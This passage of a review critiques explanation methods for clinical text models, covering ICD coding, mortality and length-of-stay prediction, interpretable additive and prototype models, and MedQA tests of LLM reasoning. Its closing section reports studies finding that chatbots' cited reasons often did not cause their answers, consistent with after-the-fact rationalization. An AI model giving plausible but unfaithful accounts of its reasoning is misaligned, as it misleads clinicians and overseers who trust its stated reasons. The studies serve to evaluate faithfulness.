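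Many apparent failures were due to flaws in the human-marked evidence used as the standard. Two of the researchers, neither a medical expert, reviewed the cases where the highlights shared no token with the marked evidence. They found that about half had the same meaning, often because the model had picked another mention of the same condition. The coders also differed among themselves. One team had marked just enough evidence to justify each code and a second team had marked all of it, so the first team's marks should have been contained in the second's. On the notes that both teams had annotated, this was true for only 55 of the 331 codes they had in common. Some marks also make little sense in isolation, such as "in the distant past" as evidence for a history of smoking.

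The models sometimes highlighted a drug together with the disease, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles", or "ACE", a class of blood-pressure drugs, with "hypertension". They also highlighted "anxiety" for a depression code. Beckh and colleagues regard the drugs as doubtful evidence because doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. Highlighted drug names count as errors when they are compared with the coders' marks. But if the model relied on the drug name, the highlight is faithful, and it is a useful warning that the model may assign the code to a patient who takes the drug for another reason.

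A more serious gap is that the evaluation covers only codes that the human coders had assigned, including some that the model missed. The coders marked no evidence for codes that the model wrongly suggested, so neither Edin and colleagues nor Beckh and colleagues could score the highlights for them, and these are the cases in which a plausible highlight can do harm. The available results on errors cover only missed codes. With the ordinary model, AttInGrad's agreement with the coders was 43.9% for codes the model found and 35.7% for those it missed.

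Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, found further problems with MDACE. Its coders assigned codes from scratch, and their version includes only 37% of the original codes in a record. This mismatch makes PLM-ICD, which was trained on the original codes, look worse than it is. On the usual test set, 78.02% of its top eight suggestions are correct, compared with 55.34% on MDACE. MDACE also tends to mark just one passage per code. Li and colleagues therefore had medical professionals annotate 150 summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection with ICD-10 codes. The resulting dataset, RD-IV-10, has longer marked passages and more of them, about 36 per document compared with 14 in MDACE. It covers 989 of the 7,942 codes in MIMIC-IV.

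### Training models to mark evidence

Li and colleagues first tested the faithfulness of attention in three models: CAML, PLM-ICD and LAAT, a recurrent network with a similar attention layer. Given only the 200 most-attended tokens (11% to 16% of the text), PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and about 25% on the full set. Removing the most-attended tokens hurt LAAT most and PLM-ICD relatively little. Hospital notes repeat information, so a strong model can recover codes from the remaining text. Li and colleagues think this explains PLM-ICD's small loss, which would otherwise count against its highlights.

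All three agreed very poorly with the human annotators. PLM-ICD's attention scored 4.3% for exact token matches, while Gemini 2-Flash, a general-purpose language model from Google, scored 30.1% when prompted to find support for a given code. Part of this gap comes from the setup. The annotators marked about 13 tokens per code, but the attention methods had to select 200, so by a rough calculation even a perfect ranking would have scored only about 12%. More importantly, Gemini's task was different, because it received the code and looked for text to justify it without access to the coding model. The passages it found may be just what a coder needs for billing, but they do not explain PLM-ICD's output, so they cannot be faithful to it.

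Li and colleagues then used Gemini's passages as training data in two ways. First, they added a second objective to PLM-ICD's training that rewards attention weights for matching Gemini's passages. Second, they trained a new model to tag passages directly with codes, as other systems tag names of people and places, and derived each document's codes from the tags. They tested both approaches on the 50 most common codes but with different datasets, so each has its own PLM-ICD baseline. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show exact agreement with the human annotators.

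| Model | Coding macro F1 | Coding micro F1 | Whole passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 68.18 | 73.40 | 2.7 | 9.5 |
| PLM-ICD with rationale objective | 67.93 | 73.26 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| PLM-ICD (baseline for tagging) | 61.09 | 68.18 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Tagging model | 53.46 | 67.75 | 26.5 | 21.8 |

The extra objective barely reduced accuracy and achieved little. The tagging model agreed far better with the annotators, and on whole passages it beat its teacher, Gemini, which scored 18.2%. Li and colleagues describe a clear trade-off, citing the fall of 7.6 points in macro F1, but micro F1 fell by less than half a point. The tagging model found more of the true codes than PLM-ICD (76.30% against 68.76%) but also suggested more false ones, with precision down from 67.62% to 60.93%. Since macro F1 gives every code equal weight, the loss must have been mainly in the less common of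 the 50 codes. It might seem small to a hospital that mostly wants to catch common diagnoses, but not to one that cares about rarer conditions.

These gains are in plausibility. Li and colleagues tested faithfulness only on models trained on codes alone, so it is unknown whether the extra objective made PLM-ICD's attention more faithful, and Edin and colleagues' results on marked evidence give reason to doubt that it did. The tagging model has a better claim to faithfulness, because it outputs a code only if it has tagged some passage with that code. However, the network also uses the surrounding text when it tags a passage, so the tag on "hypertension" may depend partly on a drug mentioned in the next sentence.

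Human-marked passages can also serve as ordinary training examples. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this on a much larger scale in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, using 128,649 pathology reports from American cancer registries. The task was to name the organ where a cancer began, out of 69 sites. Specialists had highlighted the supporting text when they corrected an automatic coding system's suggestions. This yielded 99,125 rationales averaging 13.6 words, about 4% of a report.

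Metzner and colleagues added 96,679 of these rationales to the training data, treating each as a short report. As a control, they added the same number of additional full reports instead. They also trained models on the rationales alone, and on reports with the rationales cut out. They used two versions of a transformer for long clinical texts throughout, one with an additional attention mechanism for phrases.

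| Training text | Basic model: accuracy | Basic model: macro F1 | Phrase-attention model: accuracy | Phrase-attention model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |
| Rationales alone | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |
| Reports without their rationales | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |

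Adding all the rationales did no harm, but adding more reports helped more, and Metzner and colleagues advise spending the annotation budget on reports if the aim is accuracy. Smaller additions of rationales had unpredictable effects. Adding between 100 and 1,000 for each of ten common cancers generally lowered overall performance. Keeping only rationales with good sufficiency scores did not consistently improve it.

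The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to faithfulness. The experiment is similar to the remove-and-retrain test, but Metzner and colleagues removed the passages that specialists considered decisive instead of a model's highest-scoring tokens. They removed them only from the training text and left the test reports intact. Models trained without these passages lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy. The loss in macro F1 was somewhat larger, so the passages seem to matter more for rare cancers. A report may well name the organ several times, and the remaining mentions could be enough to learn from. Metzner and colleagues also suggest that the models may exploit accidental regularities in the data. Either way, a model can learn the task almost as well without the specialists' stated evidence in its training text. The results don't show which words such a model relies on in an intact report,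 so a highlight that matches the specialists' evidence might still miss what the model used.

Metzner and colleagues measured explainability by checking how many of the specialists' words were among those with the highest attention. Training on reports plus rationales gave the greatest overlap, although adding more reports instead did about as well for attention to single words. Training on rationales alone gave the least. They acknowledge the dispute over attention in a footnote. Their measure, like agreement with the marks in MDACE, assesses plausibility.

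## Predicting death and length of stay from hospital notes

It is harder to judge whether an explanation is even plausible when a model predicts death than when it suggests a diagnosis code. A coder can check a suggested code against the passage in the record that documents the condition, but no passage documents a future death. The outcome depends on how the patient's symptoms, test results and treatment combine, and on much that nobody wrote down, so annotators have no obvious evidence to mark.

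### LIME on kidney-stone records

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, tried LIME on ModernBERT, a recent transformer. They took 467 discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV and trained the model to predict whether each hospital stay was longer than the group's median. They criticize both LIME and SHAP but ran only LIME. The task is also somewhat artificial, because clinicians write the discharge summary at the end of the stay, when they already know its length.

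LIME's ten highest-scoring words were removed one at a time from each of 20 summaries. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first word or two and barely moved after the third or fourth. Removing random words had a weaker, more gradual effect. LIME had evidently found some words that mattered, but most of the words on each list had little effect, and a reader might take those seriously too.

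Many of the listed words had no clinical meaning. Underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your" were among the most frequent, and terms such as "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" stood out only after the researchers filtered these out. Part of the cause is that LIME's standard version for text deletes every occurrence of a word at once. Deleting "cystoscopy" may change one line of a summary, while deleting "and" changes dozens, and the output can shift simply because so much of the text is different. LIME also scores each word separately, so the credit for "chronic kidney disease" is split among three words, and each may rank low.

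However, the model may have used these words. MIMIC-IV has underscores in place of names and dates, and "Your" probably comes from the instructions to the patient at the end of the summary. Either could be more common after a long stay. In that case, LIME described the model correctly, and the flaw was in the model. "No" is informative in a hospital note because it separates "no fever" from "fever". Miok and colleagues treat the lack of clinical meaning as a defect of the explanation, but it makes the explanation less plausible, not less faithful. Filtering out such words makes the list look better but may hide a real flaw in the model.

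The last demonstration used an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease who has chest pain. LIME made 500 copies of the note, removing a random number of randomly chosen words from each, so a typical copy lacked about half of them. The classifier gave 86 copies (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One copy that scored 0.778 no longer mentioned the hypertension, the breathlessness or the raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. The classifier has only two possible answers and no option to abstain, so it returns a probability for any fragment. LIME therefore fits its linear model partly to outputs for text that the classifier would never receive in use.

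This is a weakness of the method, but the demonstration is less striking than it looks. Miok and colleagues do not give the model's score for the intact note, so 0.778 might be higher or lower than the original score. The intact note was also a few lines about a suspected heart attack, whereas the model had learned from long summaries about kidney stones. The fragment still mentioned the patient's age, diabetes, a chronic disease and nitroglycerin, so a model that relies on key terms could reasonably stay confident.

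They also list instability among LIME's failings, but did not measure it. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) provides better evidence. It applied LIME to cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens and found that, with the default 5,000 altered copies, explanations of the same report changed from run to run. Stable results required about 50,000 copies, which raised the time per report from seconds to minutes. LIME needs so many copies because it has to estimate a coefficient for every distinct word, and a long report may have a thousand. The random error in each estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so ten times as many copies reduce it by a factor of about three.

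These problems don't make LIME's scores arbitrary. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that LIME gives large coefficients to words that are pivotal for a prediction. But this guarantee is of limited help to a physician if LIME computed the explanation of a 3,000-token report from too few altered copies.

### Shortening the notes

One remedy is to give LIME fewer words to score. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) reduced each of the same 467 kidney-stone summaries to a list of keywords. Their program links consecutive words into a network and keeps those that lie on many of the shortest paths between other words, up to 512 phrases per summary. They then trained ModernBERT on either the original text or the keywords, with four different limits on input length.

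| Input limit (tokens) | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, keywords | F1, original text | F1, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.591 | 0.664 | 0.443 | 0.686 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.688 | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| 512 | 0.638 | 0.741 | 0.665 | 0.767 |
| 1,024 | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.690 | 0.743 |

Keywords were meant to help explanation, but they also gave higher accuracy than the original text at every length limit. The summaries often exceeded 6,000 tokens. With a limit of 512, the model on original text received less than a tenth of such a summary, while the keywords came from all of it. When the limit doubled, the advantage in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 6.4, as one would expect if the main problem was missing text. The experiment shows that keywords are a good way to fit a long note into a short window, but not that a model does better on keywords than on the whole note. A fairer comparison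 was possible, since ModernBERT accepts about 8,000 tokens.

Miok and colleagues restricted LIME to removing only keywords and medical terms that another program had found. They measured fidelity by removing the highest-scoring words one by one, plotting the predicted probability of a long stay, and taking the area under the curve. A smaller area means the probability fell faster, which indicates higher fidelity. Over 20 correctly predicted long stays, the area was 0.668 for the restricted LIME and 0.742 for the ordinary one.

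Like comprehensiveness, this score measures how much the prediction depends on the listed words, but it also depends on where the curve starts. A curve that stays at 0.70 has an area of 0.70. This is a lower, and therefore better, score than the 0.75 of a curve that falls steadily from 1.00 to 0.50, even though only the second explanation found words that mattered. The two areas are comparable only if both curves start from similar probabilities. With 20 cases and no significance test, the difference could also be partly chance.

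If the improvement is real, it suggests that noise kept ordinary LIME from selecting the same words, which were also available to it. But the restricted LIME cannot list underscores or "Your", no matter how heavily the classifier relies on them. A physician would see only clinical terms even if the model had learned to recognize long stays by the formatting.

Miok and colleagues also had a separate language model write reasons for each long stay, either from the note alone or from the note with the keywords placed before it. Three specialists rated the reasons for ten patients on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.58 without keywords and 3.15 with them. Most of the difference came from one specialist, whose average rose from 1.55 to 3.00 with keywords, while another slightly preferred the reasons written without them. The ratings measure only plausibility, because the language model,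 like Gemini in the coding study, had no access to the classifier.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two main arguments for no longer relying on post-hoc explanations, rather than repairing them, when the stakes are high.

Rudin first argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model on every input, it would be an interpretable replacement for the model. If it matches on 90% of inputs, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate model based on race could imitate such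 a score quite well even if the score never used race. The surrogate's explanation to a defendant, "you are high-risk because you are black", would then misstate how the score was calculated.

Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogate models, which are mainly what she meant by "explanation", and weaker against ablation. A finding that removing a word lowers the predicted risk by 0.2 is true of the model, though incomplete. Rudin also allows that a post-hoc explanation can be good enough to catch a gross error. She describes a network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of machine, and writes that even an "explainable" model would have revealed this.

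Her other main argument is that interpretable models are often as accurate as ones that people can't interpret. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions. For predicting repeat arrests, a list of three rules using age, sex and number of past offenses did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She gives a general reason for this. A finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, called the "Rashomon set", and if the set is large enough, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

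Rudin hedges the claim and confines it mostly to structured data, such as tables of meaningful quantities like age or blood pressure. Hospital notes are unstructured text, and the obvious interpretable model for text, which adds up a coefficient per word, did badly at assigning medical codes. For images, where meaningful features are also hard to define, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Whether something similar exists for hospital notes is an empirical question.

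Rudin also proposed two rules that would force developers to compare opaque models with interpretable ones. The stricter rule would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Researchers have since made such comparisons for predicting death from hospital notes.

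### A prediction that is a sum over sections

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, built a model called CALM, which divides a note into its M sections, such as present illness, medical history and physical exam. A shared language model reads each section separately. A small output layer, different for each section, then turns the result into ℓᵢ, a pair of scores for survival and death. The prediction is the average of these scores plus a learned bias b:

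z = (1/M) × Σ ℓᵢ + b, summed over i = 1 to M

The softmax function converts z into probabilities. With two outcomes, these probabilities depend only on the difference between the death score and the survival score, and this difference is the section's contribution to the risk. The average contribution plus the bias gives the log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival.

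In an invented example, a note has three sections with contributions of +1.2 for present illness, −3.0 for medical history and −1.8 for medications, and the bias is −0.4. The average contribution is −1.2, and adding the bias gives log-odds of −1.6, or a 17% probability of death. A physician who thinks the present illness should count neither for nor against the patient can set its contribution to zero. The log-odds then fall to −2.0 and the probability to 12%.

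Such an explanation is faithful by construction about how much each section contributes to the prediction. The language model reads each section separately, so the medical history cannalter the contribution of the present illness, and the physician sees the same numbers that the model added up. The method requires no sampling, baseline or surrogate model.

The admission notes in this study had only eight sections, so CALM explains a patient's risk with eight numbers, one per section, and a bias. Within a section, CALM is as opaque as any other language model. The number for "present illness" comes from a network with up to eight billion weights, and if the section includes "denies chest pain", the number doesn't show whether the network took "denies" into account. Finding out would require using an attribution method within the section, with all the problems that involves.

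K and colleagues rank sections by the average absolute value of their contributions. On admission notes, "Present Illness" and "Allergies" ranked highest, though allergies are a surprising predictor of death in intensive care. The formula may partly explain this result, because adding a constant to one section's contribution and subtracting it from another's can change the ranking without changing any prediction. If "Allergies" contributed −2 for every patient, it would rank as highly influential even though it wouldn't help distinguish between patients. Ranking sections by how much their contributions vary between patients would avoid this problem.

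### Turning notes into answers

Shorter sections make the explanation more detailed. An earlier paper, *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025), turned admission notes into answers to 50 fixed questions, such as the patient's age, heart rate or history of cancer. A large language model read 1,000 notes, proposed 20 questions for each and scored each question's importance. The researchers merged duplicates among the 20,000 proposals, kept the 50 most important, and had the large model answer them for every patient. A smaller model then learned to predict death from the answers.

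This lets hospitals control what the model can use, because they can remove a question about employment or gender, or one whose answer reveals the outcome. Using only the answers lowered the best AUC from 0.889 to 0.860 with one family of models and from 0.882 to 0.869 with another. The smallest models lost about four points. Between 40% and 50% of the answers were "N/A". K and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows which information was available to the predictor but not how each answer affected the result, and suggest an additive design as the next step.

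CALM, which uses that design, gives each of the 50 answers its own contribution, so the researchers can plot how the contribution changes with the answer. Risk rose with age, and "unresponsive" patients scored higher than those "awake and alert". The plots also showed that CALM mistakenly assigned different risks to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing.

A language model extracts the answers from the note, an opaque step that may introduce errors. CALM's explanation is therefore faithful only from the answers onward. A contribution from "history of malignancy" shows how the predictor used the extracted answer, but someone has to check the note to see whether the patient had cancer.

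### What the sum costs

K and colleagues tested CALM with up to seven language models on three datasets. Two describe the same MIMIC-III patients, one with admission notes split into eight sections and the other with 50 answers. The task for both is to predict death in hospital. The third contains MIMIC-IV discharge notes split into 22 sections, and the task is to predict death within 30 days of discharge.

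They mainly report AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. AUC-PR is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on the first two datasets and 0.03 on the third, because those are the shares of patients who died. In the table, "ordinary" means the same language model trained on the whole text at once.

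| Language model | Admission notes: ordinary | Admission notes: CALM | Answers: ordinary | Answers: CALM | Discharge notes: ordinary | Discharge notes: CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.457 | 0.448 | 0.430 | 0.418 | 0.251 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.494 | 0.470 | 0.458 | 0.427 | 0.258 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.532 | 0.496 | 0.467 | 0.451 | – | – |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.522 | 0.482 | 0.454 | 0.450 | – | – |
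| MediPhi | 0.508 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.442 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.510 | 0.481 | 0.469 | 0.428 | 0.267 | 0.276 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.514 | 0.479 | 0.448 | 0.440 | 0.249 | 0.251 |

K and colleagues call CALM's performance "comparable" to that of ordinary models, which is fair for the discharge notes. CALM raised AUC-PR for all four models, but by 0.011 at most, and the test set included only 261 deaths. It lowered AUC for the two Qwen models. The training set had only 2,534 notes, and with so little data, restricting a model may not reduce its accuracy, because a less restricted model cannot learn reliable interactions.

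On the other two datasets, AUC-PR was lower for every model, by an average of 0.032 on admission notes and 0.019 on the answers. The largest model, Qwen3 8B, dropped from 0.532 to 0.496 on admission notes, about level with an ordinary Qwen3 1.7B (0.494). The additive structure therefore lowered AUC-PR about as much as switching to a model a fifth of the size. Calling the results "comparable" understates a loss this consistent, even if many hospitals would accept it.

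With Qwen3 8B, explaining predictions with 50 separate contributions lowered the score by 0.081, more than twice the loss with eight contributions. An ordinary model scored 0.532 on admission notes and 0.467 on the answers, and CALM scored 0.451 on the answers. Most of the loss therefore came from replacing the notes with answers.

CALM loses accuracy because it cannot combine information from different sections. A laboratory value may be normal for one age and alarming for another. A variant called CALM² adds a term ℓᵢⱼ for every pair of sections:

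z = ((1 − β)/M) × Σ ℓᵢ + (β/P) × Σ ℓᵢⱼ

P is the number of pairs, and β sets how much weight the pairs receive. To limit computation, the model reads each section only once and computes the pair terms from the condensed results. Eight sections form 28 pairs, which a determined reader could still inspect, but 50 answers form 1,225.

K and colleagues tested CALM² on admission notes, with four settings on each of five language models. It had a higher AUC-PR than plain CALM in 10 of the 20 cases, although they write that it outperforms CALM. No setting helped with Phi-3.5-mini, and the results with Qwen3 8B ranged from 0.482 to 0.504. Because the scores come from the test set, picking the best of the four settings also overstates how well CALM² performs.

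Distillation worked better. It trains CALM on both the true outcomes and the probabilities that an ordinary model gives for the same patients, and it beat plain CALM in 14 of 15 cases. With Qwen3 8B, it reached 0.517 and cut CALM's gap to the ordinary model by more than half. One version with Gemma 3 reached 0.524, better than the 0.510 of the ordinary model it learned from. The distilled CALM is a surrogate that makes the predictions itself, so it doesn't matter whether it works the same way as the ordinary model.

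### Comparison with a typical patient

Physicians often reason from earlier cases, and Rudin had cited networks that do something similar with images. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to hospital admission notes. Its model, ProtoPatient, predicts diagnoses rather than death or length of stay, but it is a useful test of whether an interpretable model must be less accurate.

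For each of 1,266 diagnoses, ProtoPatient learns attention weights that condense the relevant parts of a note into a vector v, and a prototype vector u that represents a typical case. The score for the diagnosis is σ(−d), where d is the distance between v and u, and σ is the function CAML uses to turn a number into a probability. Notes closer to the prototype score higher. As written, the score cannot exceed 0.5, so it ranks patients but is not a true probability. The physician sees the highlighted parts of the note alongside a "prototypical patient" from the training data.

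ProtoPatient was more accurate than the opaque models. On MIMIC-III, its AUC averaged over diagnoses was 86.9% and its AUC-PR was 21.2%, compared with 83.5% and 13.4% for PubMedBERT, a transformer trained on medical articles. The gains were largest for rare diagnoses. Some of the improvement came from using separate attention for each diagnosis and smaller vectors, which raised PubMedBERT's AUC to 84.7% without prototypes. On 1,118 notes from another source, labeled with five common conditions, ProtoPatient scored 87.4% and PubMedBERT 82.1% without further training.

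The explanation is less direct than "this patient looks like that patient" implies. ProtoPatient compares a new note with the learned vector, then displays the training patient closest to that vector, whose record is not used in the calculation. Each diagnosis also has only one prototype, so everyone with suspected pneumonia gets the same comparison, although the disease can present in many ways. The highlights are attention weights, which have the same weaknesses here as in medical coding.

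van Aken and colleagues tested the highlights by masking them step by step and watching performance fall, for sepsis, pneumonia and brain hemorrhage. Performance fell faster with ProtoPatient's highlights than with those of LIME, occlusion and two gradient methods, and they took this as proof of greater faithfulness. However, they ran the other methods on PubMedBERT, and ProtoPatient may just be more sensitive to missing words.

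Two doctors also reviewed 20 patient letters. They found 17 of 23 prototypical patients helpful for reaching a decision. Their ratings of the highlights are more informative because, unlike the marked evidence in MDACE, they cover wrong predictions. The doctors judged the highlights mostly relevant for 78 of 88 correctly predicted diagnoses and for 50 of 71 incorrectly predicted ones. A relevant-looking highlight was therefore a poor guide to whether the prediction was right, although some of those 50 diagnoses may have been real risks that never materialized.

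### Suppressing what the model should not use

CALM and ProtoPatient show the user part of the calculation but do not stop a model from learning patterns specific to one hospital's paperwork. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts during training. Their method, CAST, uses data from MIMIC-IV, the same collection as CALM's third dataset, to predict death within 30 days of discharge.

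CAST relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal representation of each token as a combination of a few features, here 64 out of 8,192. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of text. Mu and Chen gave a commercial language model the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and asked what the passages had in common. They did this three times per feature and marked it for suppression only if all three answers classified it as an artifact of formatting or anonymization with no bearing on death. Such artifacts include line breaks, semicolons in lists and the placeholders for removed names and dates. The placeholders resemble the underscores that LIME had found in the kidney-stone records.

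If h is the representation of a token, zⱼ the strength of feature j and wⱼ the direction that represents it, CAST replaces h with

h − Σ zⱼwⱼ, summed over the suppressed features

and trains the later layers of the model on the result. This leaves the rest of the representation alone, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Clinical information survives for that reason, but information about formatting may survive too.

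The table compares CAST with ordinary training for two medical transformers and one of the three types of autoencoder. "Layer" is where the suppression takes place, and both versions train only the layers above it on the task. All the models were trained on MIMIC-IV, and the last two columns show their performance on MIMIC-III.

| Model and layer | MIMIC-IV AUC: ordinary / CAST | MIMIC-IV AUC-PR: ordinary / CAST | MIMIC-III AUC: ordinary / CAST | MIMIC-III AUC-PR: ordinary / CAST |
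|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 / 0.843 | 0.209 / 0.236 | 0.803 / 0.828 | 0.252 / 0.270 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 / 0.858 | 0.231 / 0.246 | 0.826 / 0.842 | 0.263 / 0.274 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 / 0.852 | 0.243 / 0.236 | 0.850 / 0.843 | 0.277 / 0.270 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 / 0.874 | 0.265 / 0.270 | 0.848 / 0.853 | 0.279 / 0.281 |

CAST usually helped a little and sometimes hurt. Mu and Chen tested eight combinations of model, layer and autoencoder on MIMIC-IV, and found a significant improvement in AUC in four and in AUC-PR in none. The ordinary models could also have been stronger. Suppression at layer 11 leaves only the last of twelve layers to learn the task, and when Mu and Chen trained all of ClinicalBERT's layers above layer 4 without suppression, its AUC was 0.842. Deleting the artifacts from the text before training gave 0.855 at layer 11,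 nearly as good as CAST's 0.858, though this did not work as well elsewhere. GPT-4, with no training on the task, had a higher F1 (0.324) than any version of CAST at the standard cutoff.

Mu and Chen present CAST as a remedy for models that fail in new settings, but they report no results from outside the training hospital. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Mu and Chen say that MIMIC-III does not test a move to a new setting. MIMIC-III is also not wholly new to the model, because 120,000 of its notes were used to train the autoencoder. The two collections overlap in time, so some patients may be in both. Because CAST is meant to ignore formatting, a proper test would use notes from another hospital, which would be formatted differently.

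CAST also explains individual predictions, using a gradient to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the risk. On 30 documents, Mu and Chen compared these estimates with the effect of removing each feature. Both methods ranked the features in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.976, but the estimated sizes were off by an average of 38%. Few of the explanations discussed so far have been checked so directly against the model.

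The feature names are the weakest part of the explanations, and no clinician checked them. One feature that raises the predicted risk is labeled in the main results as "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease. The appendix describes it as "worsening of existing symptoms", and the sample passage lists a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which sounds like the standard advice on when to call a doctor. The appendix also has a feature for a "soft" abdomen, a normal finding, that raises the risk more than any feature in the main list, and another for patients who have improved. A physician who saw "COPD exacerbation" next to a high score would know how much the feature influenced the prediction but would misunderstand what the model had found in the note.

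## Medical exam questions: do the stated reasons drive the answer?

People who ask a commercial chatbot a medical question see the model's stated reasons, and rarely see attributions or a sum of contributions. Researchers have tested these stated reasons mostly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and has one correct option, so researchers can easily alter the text and check whether the model still picks the same option.

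A stated reason could drive the answer in two ways. The fact it cites may have influenced the model's choice, or writing the reason down may have helped produce the answer. The first can happen without the second, since a model may use a fact in its internal computation without needing to write about it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three. Three of the experiments used the same 100 MedQA questions, and in the fourth, people rated the models' medical advice.

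### Ratings by physicians and laypeople

Five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies to 30 posts from a public forum where patients ask doctors for advice. The raters did not know which model had written each reply. The scales ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better except for potential harm.

| Model | Physicians: accuracy | Physicians: completeness | Physicians: potential harm | Laypeople: actionability | Laypeople: ease of understanding | Laypeople: trustworthiness |
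|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.87 | 4.03 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.83 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT, while the laypeople trusted all three about equally. Afolabi and colleagues write that lay ratings barely separated the models. This is true of trust but not of actionability, on which the lay ratings of ChatGPT and Gemini differed more than the physicians' accuracy ratings did. Across the 30 posts, lay trust rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47) but hardly at all for Claude (0.12) or ChatGPT (0.03). Laypeople found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when the replies were more accurate and complete. These correlations are shaky because the researchers computed 45 of them without correcting for multiple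 comparisons, and the raters agreed only moderately.

The physicians' scores can measure only plausibility, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as ratings of faithfulness. The prompt also asked for concise advice, not for reasons.

### Removing a cited fact

In the first MedQA experiment, each model had to write up to five reasoning steps before its answer and support each with an exact quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked again. The answer changed in 10% of cases for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. They took this as a sign that many of the cited steps had not caused the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, also calls the pattern consistent with after-the-fact rationalization. The experiment removed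 parts of the patient's description and did not alter the written reasoning, although both sources describe it as removing reasoning steps. The result therefore bears only on whether the cited facts mattered.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used a similar procedure to test six other models on 150 MedQA questions. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to MedGemma-27B, which Google trained on medical text. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted the explicit mention of one concept at a time, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. They report that only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal, although their scores for the individual models average about 25%.

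The worked example concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked which finding was most likely, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, a feature of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome. It cited five concepts.

| Concept removed | Answer afterwards | Verdict |
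|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Not used |
| Heart defect | Changed, to a sign of bowel obstruction | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Not used |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the case scores 0.60. But the case as printed never mentions DiGeorge syndrome, which the model inferred, and low parathyroid hormone appears only among the answer options. It is hard to see what anyone could have deleted from the patient's description for either one. If the text stayed the same, the model gave a different answer to the same question. That is quite possible, because GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer on one of three attempts when the researchers only reworded the case.

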